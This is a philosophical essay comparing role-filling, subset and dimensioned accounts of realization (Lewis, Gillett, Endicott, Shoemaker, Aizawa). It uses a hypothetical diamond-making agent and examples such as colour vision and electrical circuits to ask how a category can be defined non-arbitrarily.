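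To settle how nearly something must fill a role in everyday psychology, Lewis proposes collecting the platitudes that everyone knows about mental states and requiring only that most of them be true. Suppose we did the same for diamond with four platitudes: it scratches glass, it is transparent, it conducts heat far better than glass does, and it burns to carbon dioxide. If we require all four, a black diamond fails because it is opaque. If we require only three, it passes, but so does moissanite, a silicon carbide gem that meets every condition except the last. No simple count gives the right answer for both stones. The programmers would have to give burning to carbon dioxide more weight than transparency, and to do that they would already need to know which stones should count as diamond.

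Lewis concedes that there is often no fact about how well a state must fit a role to deserve the name. His example is "dephlogisticated air", a term from a discarded theory of combustion, which he thinks may refer to oxygen or to nothing. This seems acceptable in a theory of meaning, but an agent told to produce as much dephlogisticated air as possible would have to act on one of the two answers.

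Theories can also have too many realizations. In his papers of 1970 and 1972, Lewis held that if two different sequences satisfy a theory, its terms name nothing, because there is no such thing as "the" occupant of a doubly occupied role. If an agent following this rule found two equally good candidates for the diamond, it would conclude that there was no diamond. By 1994 Lewis preferred to say that such terms are ambiguous. The second-order definition avoids the problem by counting both candidates as realizers. Making the theory more detailed would reduce the risk of finding several realizations but, as *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out, increase the risk of finding none.

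### What plays the role, and when two things play it differently

Polger and Shapiro argue that things rather than properties play functional roles. In their version, a realizer is a concrete physical thing that meets the criteria for belonging to a functional kind. They developed this version while criticizing Gillett's dimensioned account, and they acknowledge that they have yet to explain what functional roles are. Their version suits an agent whose job is to sort stones, though the agent must still check a stone's properties to tell whether it meets the criteria.

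Lawrence Shapiro had earlier argued that two realizers count as different only if they differ in the properties that contribute to doing the job. His example was corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are obviously not different realizations of a device for removing corks. Shapiro argued that the same is true of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design. Both work because they are rigid, and which metal makes them rigid does not affect how they remove a cork. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of toothed wings do count as different, because they pull the cork in different ways.

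By this criterion, diamonds made of different carbon isotopes realize the power to scratch glass in the same way, since the extra neutrons hardly affect the bonds. But they may count as different realizers of a role that includes conducting heat, because isotopically pure diamond conducts heat better than diamond with the natural mixture of isotopes.

Lewis similarly warns that one realizer can look like two, depending on how we describe it. In his example, two calculators of the same design each have a switch that selects which of two registers holds the number to be carried. Even if the switches are in different positions, so that one machine stores the number in register A and the other in register B, the same state plays the role in both, namely having the number in the register that the switch selects. Both points affect how many kinds of thing we say the realizer set contains, which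 matters in Kim's argument for splitting categories, but they don't change what belongs to the set.

Melnyk, in *Realization and the Formulation of Physicalism*, uses a much broader notion of role to say what it would be for everything to be physical. His physicalism claims that every particular object, event or property-instance that is contingent or has causes or effects is either physical, in the sense that current physics can describe it, or physically realized. One token $x$ realizes another token $y$ if and only if:

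1. $y$ belongs to a functional type, meaning that for there to be a token of that type is just for there to be a token of some type that meets a condition $C$;
2. $x$ belongs to a type that meets $C$;
3. $y$ is the very token whose existence this guarantees.

The realization is physical if $x$ belongs to a physical type that meets $C$ purely as a consequence of the physical facts and laws. Suppose, for example, that a headache is an event of some type that represents a disorder in the head. A brain event then realizes the headache if its type represents such a disorder.

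Since $C$ can be any condition, it need not be a causal role. It could require a banknote to have come from the right central bank, or a belief to represent the weather, so it could cover valued categories that a list of effects would miss. Melnyk also allows the realizer and the realized property to belong to different objects, so his view is not a flat account in Gillett's sense. He adds that we may have to discover the condition for a given type empirically, and cannot expect to find it by analysing a word.

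### How its realizer set differs from the subset account's

The two accounts agree when the role requires exactly the powers that the subset account assigns to the property. The earlier example can show how they disagree. $M$ had the powers $\{E, F\}$, while $P_1$ had $\{A, B, C, D, E, F\}$, $P_2$ had $\{E, F, G, H\}$ and $P_3$ had $\{E, G\}$. Suppose also that some event $K$ typically causes $P_1$ but not $P_2$ or $P_3$.

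| What the role requires | Realizers on the role-filling account | Realizers on the subset account |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ and $F$ | $P_1$, $P_2$ | $P_1$, $P_2$ |
| $E$ only | $P_1$, $P_2$, $P_3$ | $P_1$, $P_2$ |
| $E$ and $F$, and being typically caused by $K$ | $P_1$ | $P_1$, $P_2$ |

A role that omits one of the property's powers may therefore admit too many states. A role that specifies causes may exclude states that the subset account accepts, which can be an advantage because it answers Tiehen's objection about tickling. If the role for pain includes typically being caused by tissue damage, a kind of state that usually results from tickling doesn't qualify, whatever its effects.

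A role that includes typical causes need not exclude a stone with an unusual history. Suppose part of the role of diamond is that it typically forms under great pressure. A stone grown from gas at low pressure still counts as diamond if its atoms are arranged in a way that typically results from great pressure, because the role applies to the kind of state and not to the individual stone. But this works only if the agent describes the state broadly enough. A complete microscopic configuration will probably never occur twice, so it has no typical cause.

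We also have to specify the group in which a state must typically play the role. As *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) explains, the simplest version of the account implies that nobody could feel pain for unusual reasons and react to it in unusual ways. Lewis thought such a "madman" was possible, and said that he is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role in the appropriate population. Which population is appropriate depends partly on whether it includes us, whether it includes him, whether he is unexceptional in it, and whether it is a natural kind such as a species. Similarly, a rusty bicycle lock can be unlocked even though it won't open, because its slots are lined up and that usually allows locks of its design to open.

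These considerations can conflict. The draft paper *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that Lewis's view leaves mental states indeterminate when the population is very large, and that the relevant populations must be very large. The agent also has a problem with configurations that nobody has made. They don't yet belong to any population, so someone must first decide which existing things to group them with.

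### Kim's inheritance principle and the case for splitting

If having $M$ is just having some property that plays a role, it is hard to see how $M$ could add anything to what the realizer already does. Kim concluded that when something has $M$ because it has a realizer $P$, that instance of $M$ has the same causal powers as that instance of $P$. He called this the causal inheritance principle. So if C-fibre firing realizes someone's pain, the pain has even the firing's power to make a cell take up a tracer, which a subset theorist would deny.

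In his 1992 article on multiple realization, Kim used the principle to argue that a category with very different realizers is not a single scientific kind. If human pain and octopus pain have different realizers, their instances inherit different powers. Scientific kinds group things by their powers, so pain should be split into human pain, octopus pain and so on, as mineralogists divide jade into two minerals. Lewis relativized pain to kinds of creature but kept a single property of being in pain that humans and Martians would share.

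Fodor replied in 1997 that the special sciences contain reliable generalizations about things whose mechanisms differ greatly, so a variety of realizers doesn't disqualify a kind. Temperature seems to support him, because heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one whether the bodies are gases or solids, although molecular motion realizes temperature differently in each. If de Blanc's agent replaced temperature with gas-temperature and solid-temperature, it would lose a useful generalization and would no longer have a single quantity to control.

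Kim's argument also depends on the strong form of the inheritance principle. If an instance of pain has only the powers its role requires, two pains can have powers of the same types despite having different realizers. Even if Kim is right about science, a category can be worth valuing without being a scientific kind. Someone who wants mice caught has no reason to care that spring traps and glue traps have little else in common. Splitting makes more sense when the realizers differ in something the agent's designers care about, but the agent can't learn what that is from the inheritance principle.

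### Who writes the role?

Once someone has specified a role and how closely a state must fit it, the account meets the three conditions for a non-arbitrary test reasonably well. It applies to new configurations, and it doesn't presuppose its verdicts, because it replaces the terms it defines with variables. For the same reason, renaming "carbon" or "diamond" makes no difference to its verdicts.

However, the method requires the other words in the theory, such as "limewater", "burning" and "gas" in the theory of diamond, to keep fixed meanings. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* assumes that we already understand such words, and that they apply to unobserved things as well as familiar ones, as "bigger than" does. De Blanc's agent may have no such vocabulary, since the states of its new model have no labels. If the agent also replaced these words with variables, until only its sensory inputs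 had fixed meanings, many unrelated things might satisfy the theory. Lewis said he would not be surprised if anyone who tried to interpret theoretical terms from observations alone ran into this problem.

Even with a fixed vocabulary, someone has to choose which statements define the category. The programmers probably believed hundreds of things about diamond, including that it is expensive. If that belief were part of the role, a fall in price could leave the agent with less diamond even though no stone had changed. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, regards this as the central difficulty with defining terms by theories, since there seems to be no way to tell which of a theory's claims belong in the definition. The agent's old utility function doesn't decide this either, because it counts carbon atoms bonded to four others without recording which facts about those atoms made them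 worth counting.

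## The dimensioned account of realization

A diamond is hard because of the way its carbon atoms bond and line up, yet no carbon atom is hard. Under both the subset and role-filling accounts, the realizer of this hardness is a property of the stone, whereas a detailed physical model describes the atoms. In 2002 Carl Gillett argued that philosophers had overlooked the cases most common in science, in which the properties of a thing's parts give the whole its properties. He called the older accounts "flat" and his own "dimensioned".

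### The definition, clause by clause

Aizawa and Gillett (2011), in *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, give the fullest short statement of the definition. In simpler wording, instances of the properties or relations $F_1, \ldots, F_n$ realize an instance of a property $G$ in an individual $s$, under conditions $C$, if and only if, under those conditions:

1. the instances of $F_1, \ldots, F_n$ together contribute powers to $s$ or to its parts;
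2. in virtue of those powers, $s$ has the powers that make something an instance of $G$;
3. the dependence does not also run the other way.

Their simplest example is a water molecule, which is polar, meaning that one side is more negative than the other. Atoms differ in electronegativity, the strength with which they attract shared electrons. Oxygen scores 3.44 on the usual scale and hydrogen 2.2, and the molecule's two bonds meet at an angle of about 105 degrees. The electrons therefore cluster near the oxygen atom and make that side more negative. Here $s$ is the molecule, $G$ is its polarity, and the realizers are the electronegativities of the three atoms and the angle between the bonds. The angle must be included because the pulls along the two bonds would cancel out if the atoms lay in a straight line with the oxygen in the middle.

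The word "together" in the first clause matters because none of these realizers would make the molecule polar by itself. The second clause relies on the idea, which Gillett shares with Shoemaker, that the powers a property gives to things make it the property it is. The third clause prevents the diamond's hardness from counting as a realizer of the bonds between its atoms. The conditions $C$ include temperature and pressure. For example, a light-absorbing protein in the eye changes shape above a certain temperature and then responds to different wavelengths.

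The phrase "to $s$ or to its parts" makes the definition broader than its name suggests. In *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization*, Endicott points out that a single property of the whole could satisfy it even if the parts contribute nothing. Gillett wanted to cover flat cases too, but Endicott thinks a definition meant to capture the contribution of parts should require one.

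### Why the diamond fails the flat conditions

Gillett attributes two conditions to flat accounts. A property instance $X$ realizes a property instance $Y$ only if:

- $X$ and $Y$ belong to the same individual;
- the powers that make $Y$ an instance of its property match powers that $X$ contributes, though $X$ may contribute others as well.

His evidence for the first condition is Kim's remark that a second-order property and its realizers are properties of the same objects. His evidence for the second is Shoemaker's 2001 definition of the subset account.

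Scratching a surface means pushing its atoms out of place. Each atom inside a diamond is strongly bonded to four neighbours, which makes the whole network rigid, so a diamond can scratch glass. Graphite is also made of carbon atoms, but they form sheets that slide over one another easily, so it is soft enough to write with. The bonding and alignment of the atoms thus seem to be just what makes the diamond hard.

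The bonds and alignments meet neither of the flat conditions, however. They belong to atoms or groups of atoms, while the hardness belongs to the stone. Their powers also differ, because a carbon atom can attract electrons and hold a neighbour in place but cannot scratch glass. Gillett concludes that a flat theorist must deny that the bonding and alignment realize the hardness, and must make the same mistake about a great many cases in chemistry and biology.

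Polger and Shapiro reply that this begs the question. A flat theorist never considered the properties of single atoms as candidate realizers, because a realizer must have the powers of what it realizes. In their view, philosophers introduced realization to explain how a physical thing can belong to a functional kind, not how a composite thing comes to have the properties that let it do so. They also deny that Kim and Shoemaker accept the two conditions as Gillett states them, since both wrote about properties and Gillett's conditions are about instances. This matters little, because Polger and Shapiro agree that on a flat view the realizer and the realized property belong to the same thing. But they are right that the diamond refutes the flat accounts only for someone who already agrees that the atoms' bonding realizes its hardness.

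### Powers of different kinds

Gillett (2010), in *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization*, argues that the subset account misdescribes how properties are related in mechanistic explanations, which explain what a whole does by what its organized parts do. Such explanations connect powers of different kinds, and if the parts have no power of the same kind as the whole's, the whole's powers cannot be a subset of theirs. Gillett calls this the problem of qualitative distinctness.

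An example from his earlier work is an ion channel, a protein that lets ions (charged atoms) through the membrane of a nerve cell. When the surrounding charge changes, the parts of the protein swivel to form an open channel. The whole channel lets ions through, and we explain this by the swivelling of parts that cannot do it individually.

Pooling the parts' powers doesn't help. If $H$ is the diamond's hardness and $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ are the properties of its atoms, the power to scratch glass belongs to $\text{powers}(H)$ but to none of the sets $\text{powers}(P_i)$, so

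$$\text{powers}(H) \not\subseteq \text{powers}(P_1) \cup \cdots \cup \text{powers}(P_n).$$

The problem goes beyond a difference in amount. In *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, Endicott recalls Kim's example of a table with a mass of ten kilograms, whose smallest parts have much smaller masses. The table can tip a scale that none of its particles could tip, but the particles still have powers of the same general sort. An atom, by contrast, does not have the power to scratch glass even to a small degree.

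This seems decisive against anyone who holds both that the atoms' properties realize the hardness and that realizers must share the powers of what they realize. A subset theorist can avoid the conclusion by choosing a different realizer.

### Having parts so arranged

The obvious candidate is a structural property, that of having parts of certain kinds in a certain arrangement. A diamond has the property of consisting of carbon atoms bonded and aligned in a certain way. The stone itself has this property, though none of its atoms do, and anything that has it can scratch glass. The property therefore meets both flat conditions. Gillett foresaw this answer and named the property COMBO.

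One of Gillett's two objections to the flat account is that the original question arises again at the next level down. COMBO belongs to the diamond, while the properties of quarks and other fundamental particles belong to those particles, so the flat account cannot say how the particles realize COMBO. A flat theorist could propose a still more detailed structural property of the diamond, which Endicott calls QUARKO, but Endicott agrees with Gillett that we would still want to know how the parts determine QUARKO. Endicott replies that this is a reason to include the parts in a theory of realization, but not a reason to leave COMBO out.

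Gillett's other objection is that structural properties are superfluous. Biologists explain the opening of an ion channel by citing its protein subunits, their properties and their relations. He finds it "almost perversely profligate" to add a further property of being made up of those subunits in those relations. Endicott concedes that this explanation alone gives no reason to add it. But scientists may also want a general theory of voltage-sensitive gates that covers electrical engineering as well as nerve cells. They would then need to say what in the neuron corresponds to a gate, and the structure of the whole channel is a natural answer. This shows that it is useful to describe the whole arrangement at once, but Gillett could accept that and still deny that the description picks out an additional property with causal powers.

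Shoemaker had the opposite complaint, that properties of the parts should not count as realizers. He argued in 2007 that a realizer should be sufficient for what it realizes, and that no property of a single micro-entity is sufficient for any property of the whole. He preferred to say that a microphysical state of affairs, involving many small things and their properties, realizes the property instance. Endicott answers that the dimensioned account requires only that the parts' properties be jointly sufficient. He adds that Shoemaker's state of affairs is very close to COMBO, since both consist of microphysical parts and guarantee the higher-level property.

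Endicott concludes that the accounts are compatible. A flat account specifies what is realized, by giving the causal role of a property such as hardness and identifying the property of the whole that plays it. A dimensioned account explains how it is realized, by showing where the property that plays this role comes from. He combines them in a three-place relation, in which a property $G$ of the whole realizes a property $F$ in virtue of the properties $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ of the parts. For example, the diamond's lattice structure realizes its hardness in virtue of the properties of its atoms, and a structure of logic gates realizes a computer's capacity to process an "either/or" argument in virtue of the properties of its circuits.

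Polger and Shapiro had already rejected the suggestion that there are simply two kinds of realization, comparing it to accepting that China has a different kind of democracy from the West's. They object to calling Gillett's relation "realization", but they agree with everyone else in the dispute that the diamond's atoms determine its structure and that a stone with that structure is hard.

### The same property from different parts

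According to Aizawa and Gillett's *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, a central claim of the "received" view of sciences such as biology and psychology is that multiply realized properties are widespread in them. They define a property as multiply realized when two of its instances have different sets of realizers at the same scientific level. Without the restriction to one level, a single pain would count as multiply realized merely because we can describe its realizers either as nerve cells or as molecules.

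In an easy case from chemistry, hydrogen fluoride is polar, like water, but its polarity comes from fluorine instead of oxygen. Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, adds that hydrogen and oxygen molecules both lack a dipole moment, the measure of how unevenly charge is distributed across a molecule. Oxygen atoms pull harder on electrons than hydrogen atoms, but within each molecule the two atoms pull equally hard. Benzene has no dipole moment either, because its ring of atoms is symmetrical.

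Their most detailed case is human colour vision. Vision scientists count people as having normal colour vision if they make the usual discriminations between colours. A common check is the Ishihara test, a series of plates on which people with normal colour vision can read a numeral among coloured dots. The ability depends on three types of cone cell in the retina. Each type contains a pigment that includes a protein called an opsin, which determines the wavelengths to which the pigment is most sensitive.

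Opsins vary among people who pass the test. At position 180 in the red opsin's amino acid chain, about 44% of people have alanine and about 56% have serine. Biochemists found that the pigment with alanine absorbs light best at 552.4 nanometres and the one with serine at 556.7. The green opsin varies at the same position, with alanine in about 94% of people and serine in about 6%. The opsins' absorption properties contribute to colour vision, so Aizawa and Gillett conclude that normal colour vision has different realizers in different people.

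Kim's argument about pain suggests that scientists should split a category whenever they find different realizers. If they did, they would now recognize four types of normal colour vision, one for each combination of these red and green opsins. Instead, they keep one category and describe the variation within it as individual differences. In a more sensitive test, people with normal colour vision mix light of 545 and 670 nanometres to match light of 589 nanometres. They choose noticeably different mixtures, partly because their pigments differ. Aizawa and Gillett do not claim that scientists never split categories. Psychologists, for example, came to distinguish procedural from declarative memory after finding that different brain injuries impair them. The vision scientists He and Shevell suggested in 1994 that a version of the matching test might be useful for sorting normal observers into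 subtypes.

The matching test is also open to objection. Aizawa quotes Strappini and colleagues (2020), who object that even slight differences in colour perception would show that colour vision is not multiply realized. If people with different opsins see colours differently, perhaps they don't have the same property. Aizawa replies that they share the property for which the Ishihara test screens, despite any finer differences. He also cites transducin, a protein that passes on the signal after the pigment has absorbed light. Variation in transducin doesn't affect which wavelengths the pigment absorbs, so two people could have different transducin and still make exactly the same fine discriminations.

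The transducin example would answer the objection, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about opsins. Biophysicists have measured the absorption of the different opsins, whereas Aizawa infers that known mutations in transducin probably alter the properties that contribute to vision. The example also needs variants that leave colour vision intact. Such variants plausibly exist, but he does not document any.

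Polger and Shapiro complain that on this account any difference, even of a single molecule, creates a new realization. Aizawa denies this. The two red opsins also differ in polarity, but that difference doesn't count because it does not contribute to colour discrimination. Gillett made the same point with two aluminium corkscrews, one of which contains a trace element that tints it yellow without affecting the structure of the metal. The tint has nothing to do with pulling corks, so the two corkscrews do not provide two realizations. On Gillett's view, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do provide two, because different atoms make them rigid, whereas Shapiro counts them as one.

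### Can an instance be multiply realized?

Polger and Shapiro argue that the account contradicts itself. Their argument has three premises:

1. Only property instances are ever realized, and at least one of them is.
2. Some things that are realized are multiply realized.
3. No property instance is multiply realized.

The first two premises imply that some property instances are multiply realized, which the third denies. Polger and Shapiro trace the contradiction to the first premise, which they attribute to Gillett. The third seems obvious to them because instances are not repeatable. They mention a possible exception, a single pain whose realizers change while it lasts, but multiple realization is also supposed to cover different people and animals.

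Endicott (2010), in *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion*, reports that Gillett also rejects the first premise. Endicott then offers his own way to do without it. He first defines realization for properties, saying that $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ realize $F$ when an object has $F$, its parts have $P_1, \ldots, P_n$, and the powers $F$ gives the object come from the powers $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ give the parts. He then extends the relation to instances with a rule that an instance of $F$ is realized by the instances of $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ in the object's parts if and only if those properties realize $F$. Both properties and instances can then be realized, which removes the contradiction.

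Endicott models his approach on Kim's treatment of supervenience, the relation in which things cannot differ at a higher level without differing at a lower one. Kim defined supervenience for properties and used a similar rule to extend it to events. An argument just like Polger and Shapiro's would imply that Kim contradicted himself, so Endicott concludes that something is wrong with the argument.

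The difficulty seems to be one of wording. Aizawa and Gillett's definition applies to properties, and a property is multiply realized only if two of its instances have different realizers. The definition does not require any single instance to have more than one set of realizers at a level.

### What "in virtue of" leaves out

The phrase "in virtue of" in the second clause is a bigger problem. Polger and Shapiro compare Gillett's account to the joke explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "virtus dormitiva", a power to put people to sleep. We already knew that the diamond's properties depend on those of its atoms, and they argue that saying the atoms' properties realize the diamond's only repeats this.

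Endicott wants to save the dimensioned account but largely agrees with this criticism. Apart from "in virtue of", the definition implies only that properties have instances, that they give things powers, and that the parts determine the whole. Emergentists could accept all of this. They believe some wholes have powers that nothing about their parts explains, and they can add that a basic law of nature links each such power to a certain arrangement of parts. Only the phrase "in virtue of", which Gillett leaves undefined, separates his view from theirs.

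In 2007 Gillett replaced the phrase with a requirement that the powers of the parts "comprise" the power of the whole, which they do when the mechanisms they ground jointly implement the mechanism that the whole's power grounds. Endicott objects that "implement" and "ground" are undefined too. Many philosophers and computer scientists use "implement" to mean "realize", and if Gillett does so the definition is circular. Gillett answers that he is describing a family of connected concepts that scientists already use, not trying to replace them. Aizawa, replying to other critics with a similar complaint, says that the parts' contribution of powers explains the dependence, and asks what is missing. The account seems to lack a way to tell a contribution from a mere correlation that a law guarantees.

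Polger and Shapiro also object that the account lumps together different kinds of dependence. Grains of sand contribute to a pile, a molecule's kinetic energy to the temperature of a gas, carbon atoms to a diamond, and a lever and screw to a corkscrew. These contributions may differ in kind, but Gillett calls them all realization. Aizawa replies that he and Gillett distinguish realization, which relates properties, from constitution and implementation. Constitution relates a thing to its parts, as a cell to its organelles. Implementation relates activities, as when the binding of one protein to another contributes to the contraction of a muscle. These distinctions separate cases by the sort of item involved. But in all of Polger and Shapiro's examples the properties of parts determine a property of the whole, so the distinctions don't explain how the determination differs from case to case,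 which is what Polger and Shapiro wanted to know.

Endicott proposes a revision that addresses both complaints. On his version, the properties of a thing's parts realize a property of the whole, under certain background conditions, if and only if:

1. the parts and the whole have these properties;
2. under those conditions, parts with these properties necessitate that the whole has its property;
3. the parts' having their properties and powers explains the whole's having its property and powers, but not vice versa.

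He distinguishes explanations by how much organization they involve. At one end are aggregates, such as the mass of a pile of sand, which is the sum of the masses of the grains and stays the same if we swap them around. At the other end are mechanisms such as a nerve cell, whose parts do different jobs, so that swapping them would stop it working. By these criteria a diamond's mass is an aggregate property, but its hardness falls somewhere between the two ends. Rearranging the same atoms as graphite would destroy the hardness, yet the atoms in the lattice don't do different jobs.

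Philosophers also disagree about what an explanation is, so Endicott has not removed every unclear term. But scientists have established ways to judge whether a diamond's bonds explain its hardness, and no comparable ways to judge whether one thing holds "in virtue of" another. His version also excludes the emergentist's brute laws, since a brute law would satisfy the second condition but not the third.

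### Which arrangements belong to the realizer set?

Let an arrangement $a$ be a complete list of parts, their properties and their relations. With the background conditions fixed, Endicott's version yields the realizer set

$$R_D(G) = \{\, a : a \text{ necessitates and explains a whole's having } G \,\}.$$

The members of this set are already in the form that a fine-grained physical model uses to describe the world, which should appeal to anyone designing the diamond-making agent. A flat account also requires treating each arrangement as a property of the whole.

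Once we take that step, the dimensioned set is the more selective of the two. Let $S_a$ be the structural property of having parts in arrangement $a$. If $a$ belongs to $R_D(G)$, then everything that has $S_a$ also has $G$. By Baysan's argument, $\text{powers}(G) \subseteq \text{powers}(S_a)$, so $S_a$ passes the subset test. Neither Baysan nor Endicott draws this comparison, but it follows from their definitions. The converse fails because, if a basic law gave some arrangement the power to scratch glass and nothing about the parts explained this, the structural property could pass the subset test while the arrangement stayed outside $R_D(G)$.

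Like the subset account, the dimensioned account has to start from a list of the property's powers. Gillett's example concerns a diamond's hardness, which is a different property from being diamond. Cubic boron nitride has a lattice like diamond's, with boron and nitrogen atoms in place of carbon. The arrangement of its atoms explains why it is also very hard, so it belongs to the realizer set for hardness. Only a longer list of powers would exclude it from the realizer set for diamond.

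The requirement of an explanation can be hard to apply. Aizawa thinks that the amino acids in an opsin and their sequence explain which wavelengths it absorbs, but he concedes that proteins are usually too complex for anyone to work this out. Scientists can measure the absorption instead, but that shows only that the protein has the power, not how the arrangement of its amino acids produces it. If membership required someone to have the explanation, many ordinary proteins would be excluded until someone found it.

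Endicott considers the related worry that realization would depend on scientists' interests, since these partly determine which explanation they give. The realization of a dinosaur's circulatory system surely didn't depend on whether anyone would later study it. He answers that parts "provide an explanation" if citing them would help someone understand the property, whether or not anyone ever does. Membership is then a fact about the arrangement, though applying the test to an unfamiliar arrangement still requires finding the explanation or having good evidence that there is one.

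Interests also affect how finely we divide the set. Shapiro objects that since every quark in a nerve cell helps to determine the cell's properties, Gillett must count a change in a single quark as a new realization of the cell's signalling. Endicott replies that explanations of signalling usually stop well above the level of quarks, and only the parts cited in those explanations count as realizers. Everything else needed for a sufficient condition belongs to the background. A change in one quark then no longer creates a new realizer, but to determine whether a complete microscopic configuration belongs to the set, we must check the background as well as the realizers.

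The account is least helpful with properties that depend on a thing's history or surroundings. The arrangement of fibres and ink in a banknote can't explain why it is genuine, since a perfect forgery could have the same arrangement. Endicott considers enlarging the whole in such cases, so that an evolving species, for example, could count as one individual extended through time, with earlier and later animals as its parts. A banknote would similarly have to be part of a whole that includes the central bank. He thinks it safer to keep his definition unchanged and use a different theory for such properties.

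## Does having the causal powers suffice for having the property?

Suppose an agent has a complete list of diamond's causal powers and finds a configuration that has all of them. The subset account counts the configuration as a realizer of diamond. But if something could have all those powers without being diamond, passing the subset test would not establish that the configuration is diamond. The test could still rule out configurations that lack some of the powers, because a realizer that guarantees diamond must have all of them.

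The test therefore depends on a principle that Gibb calls Sufficiency, that having the powers associated with a property is enough for having the property. For a property $M$ and any thing $x$,

$$\text{powers}(M) \subseteq \text{powers}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; M(x).$$

Baysan, in *Causal Powers and the Necessity of Realization*, locates the point at which the subset account needs this principle. Let $P$ have the powers $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$ and $Q$ have $\{c_1, c_2\}$, so that $P$ realizes $Q$. To conclude that whatever has $P$ also has $Q$, we have to reason as follows:

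1. Having $P$ necessitates having $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$.
2. Having $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ necessitates having $c_1$ and $c_2$.
3. Having $c_1$ and $c_2$ necessitates having $Q$.
4. So having $P$ necessitates having $Q$.

Step 2 is a matter of logic. Step 1 requires that properties guarantee their powers, and step 3 requires Sufficiency, the converse. Baysan argues that unless both principles hold, the subset account cannot explain why a realizer necessitates what it realizes.

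He means the strictest kind of necessity, which would hold even under different laws of nature. Wilson requires only that the actual laws guarantee the connection. The weaker guarantee is enough for the agent, since it will only build things under the actual laws. But the agent still needs step 3 to hold under those laws.

Sufficiency is easy to confuse with the weaker principle, assumed in Shoemaker's 2007 book, that no two properties have the same causal profile under the actual laws. $P$ and $Q$ satisfy this principle because $P$ has a power that $Q$ lacks, but it doesn't follow that everything with $P$ has $Q$. In his review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, McLaughlin formulates the stronger assumption that Shoemaker could have made, which is that a thing has a property if and only if it has some property with the same forward-looking causal features.

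### McLaughlin's objection

Shoemaker's 2007 definition made the problem worse by also comparing backward-looking powers, since a realized property such as red has more of these than a realizer such as scarlet. McLaughlin objected that having the smaller set does not guarantee having the larger one. In Pineda and Vicente's example, a library that owns every philosophy book must own every metaphysics book, but it needn't own every book in the humanities.

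Shoemaker wrote repeatedly that a realizer is sufficient for what it realizes, but his definition of realization doesn't guarantee this. For example, it doesn't guarantee that scarlet things are red. McLaughlin adds that the definition lets one property realize another that it merely causes. Shoemaker meant a closer relation than causation, in which having the realized property consists in having the realizer.

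The backward-looking powers might also revive the exclusion problem. Once they are included, the realized property and its realizer each have some powers that the other lacks, so the realized property is no longer part of its realizer. Pineda and Vicente think this difficulty is less serious, since two overlapping line segments share some points and nobody asks which segment those points really belong to. They consider the failure to guarantee the realized property more serious, because physicalists hold that physical properties determine all the others.

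### What Shoemaker gave up

Shoemaker escaped the objection by returning to forward-looking powers alone, but this made his account vulnerable again to Boyd's example of two substances that have the same effects but different ingredients. If they really are different substances, each still passes the subset test for the other, so an agent told to make one could make large quantities of the other and pass the test.

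Shoemaker answers that there cannot be two such substances. His answer assumes that things with different origins also differ in what they can do now, which is plausible for a compound.

The claim that having the causal powers suffices for having the property is much less plausible for a wedding ring. An atom-for-atom replica can be worn, melted and sold in the same circumstances as the original, and a jeweller would react to both in the same way. A photograph of the wedding may record which ring is which, but then the photograph has the power to settle the question, not the ring. If the owner values the ring because it is the one the couple exchanged, a list of its forward-looking powers leaves out what she values. Shoemaker could reply that his theory covers only properties whose instances are causes or effects, and that having been at a certain wedding isn't such a property. That may protect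 the theory, but it doesn't help an agent that has to look after the ring.

Restoring backward-looking powers would not help either, because the same processes could have produced both rings. Pineda and Vicente suggest that backward-looking powers are redundant, except in explaining mental properties. Diamond can form from carbon under pressure because carbon under pressure has the forward-looking power to become diamond. An agent that knew the forward-looking powers of everything could therefore work out how a ring might have been produced, but it would still need a record to know how that ring was actually produced.

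By retreating, Shoemaker thus loses only the ability to distinguish kinds that differ solely in their possible causes, if there are any such kinds. Neither definition could capture the actual history of a particular thing.

### Do properties consist of powers or confer them?

The simplest way to secure Sufficiency is to adopt the cluster theory, on which a property is just a set of powers, so anything that has the powers has the property. Gibb acknowledges this but argues that the theory has an absurd consequence, which she illustrates with an electrical circuit.

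The circuit has three switches. Switch A can be in position 1 or 2, switch B in 3 or 4, and switch C in 5 or 6. Three of its bulbs matter here:

- The yellow bulb shines if A is in 1 and C is in 5, or if A is in 2, B in 4 and C in 5.
- The green bulb shines if A is in 1, B in 3 and C in 5.
- The red bulb shines if A is in 2, B in 4 and C in 5.

Having A in 1 gives the circuit the power to light the yellow bulb if C is in 5, and the power to light the green bulb if B is in 3 and C is in 5. The conjunctive property of having A in 1 and B in 4 also gives the circuit the first power. But it does not give the second, because B cannot be in 3 and 4 at once. The conjunctive property therefore seems to have only some of the powers that go with having A in 1. By Sufficiency, every circuit with A in 1 would then also have B in 4, including circuits with B in 3.

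A defender of Sufficiency can look for powers that the conjunctive property has and the simpler one lacks. For example, someone could add a battery and a wire between the red and yellow bulbs, so that the red bulb would shine whenever B was in 4. Gibb answers by adding a feature to both properties, such as a strip of wood that leaves no room for the wire. She expects the same method to eliminate every other additional power, though she admits she cannot go through them all.

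Her argument uses Shoemaker's strict notion of a conditional power, on which a circuit with B in 4 has no powers that depend on B's being in 3. The agent can avoid this problem with the more lenient notion from Baysan's argument for power inheritance, on which a property's powers are those the laws guarantee to everything that has it. Every circuit with A in 1 and B in 4 would light the red bulb if someone moved A to 2 and C to 5, but a circuit with A in 1 and B in 3 would not. Having A in 1 doesn't guarantee this power, so it correctly fails the test for the conjunctive property. This comparison, which neither Gibb nor Baysan makes, suggests that the circuit refutes Sufficiency only for powers in Shoemaker's strict sense.

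Gibb also considers an amended definition, on which a realizer must both have the property's powers and entail the property. This would be safe, but only because of the entailment requirement. An agent could not use the definition as a test, because the agent would first have to know whether a configuration guarantees diamond.

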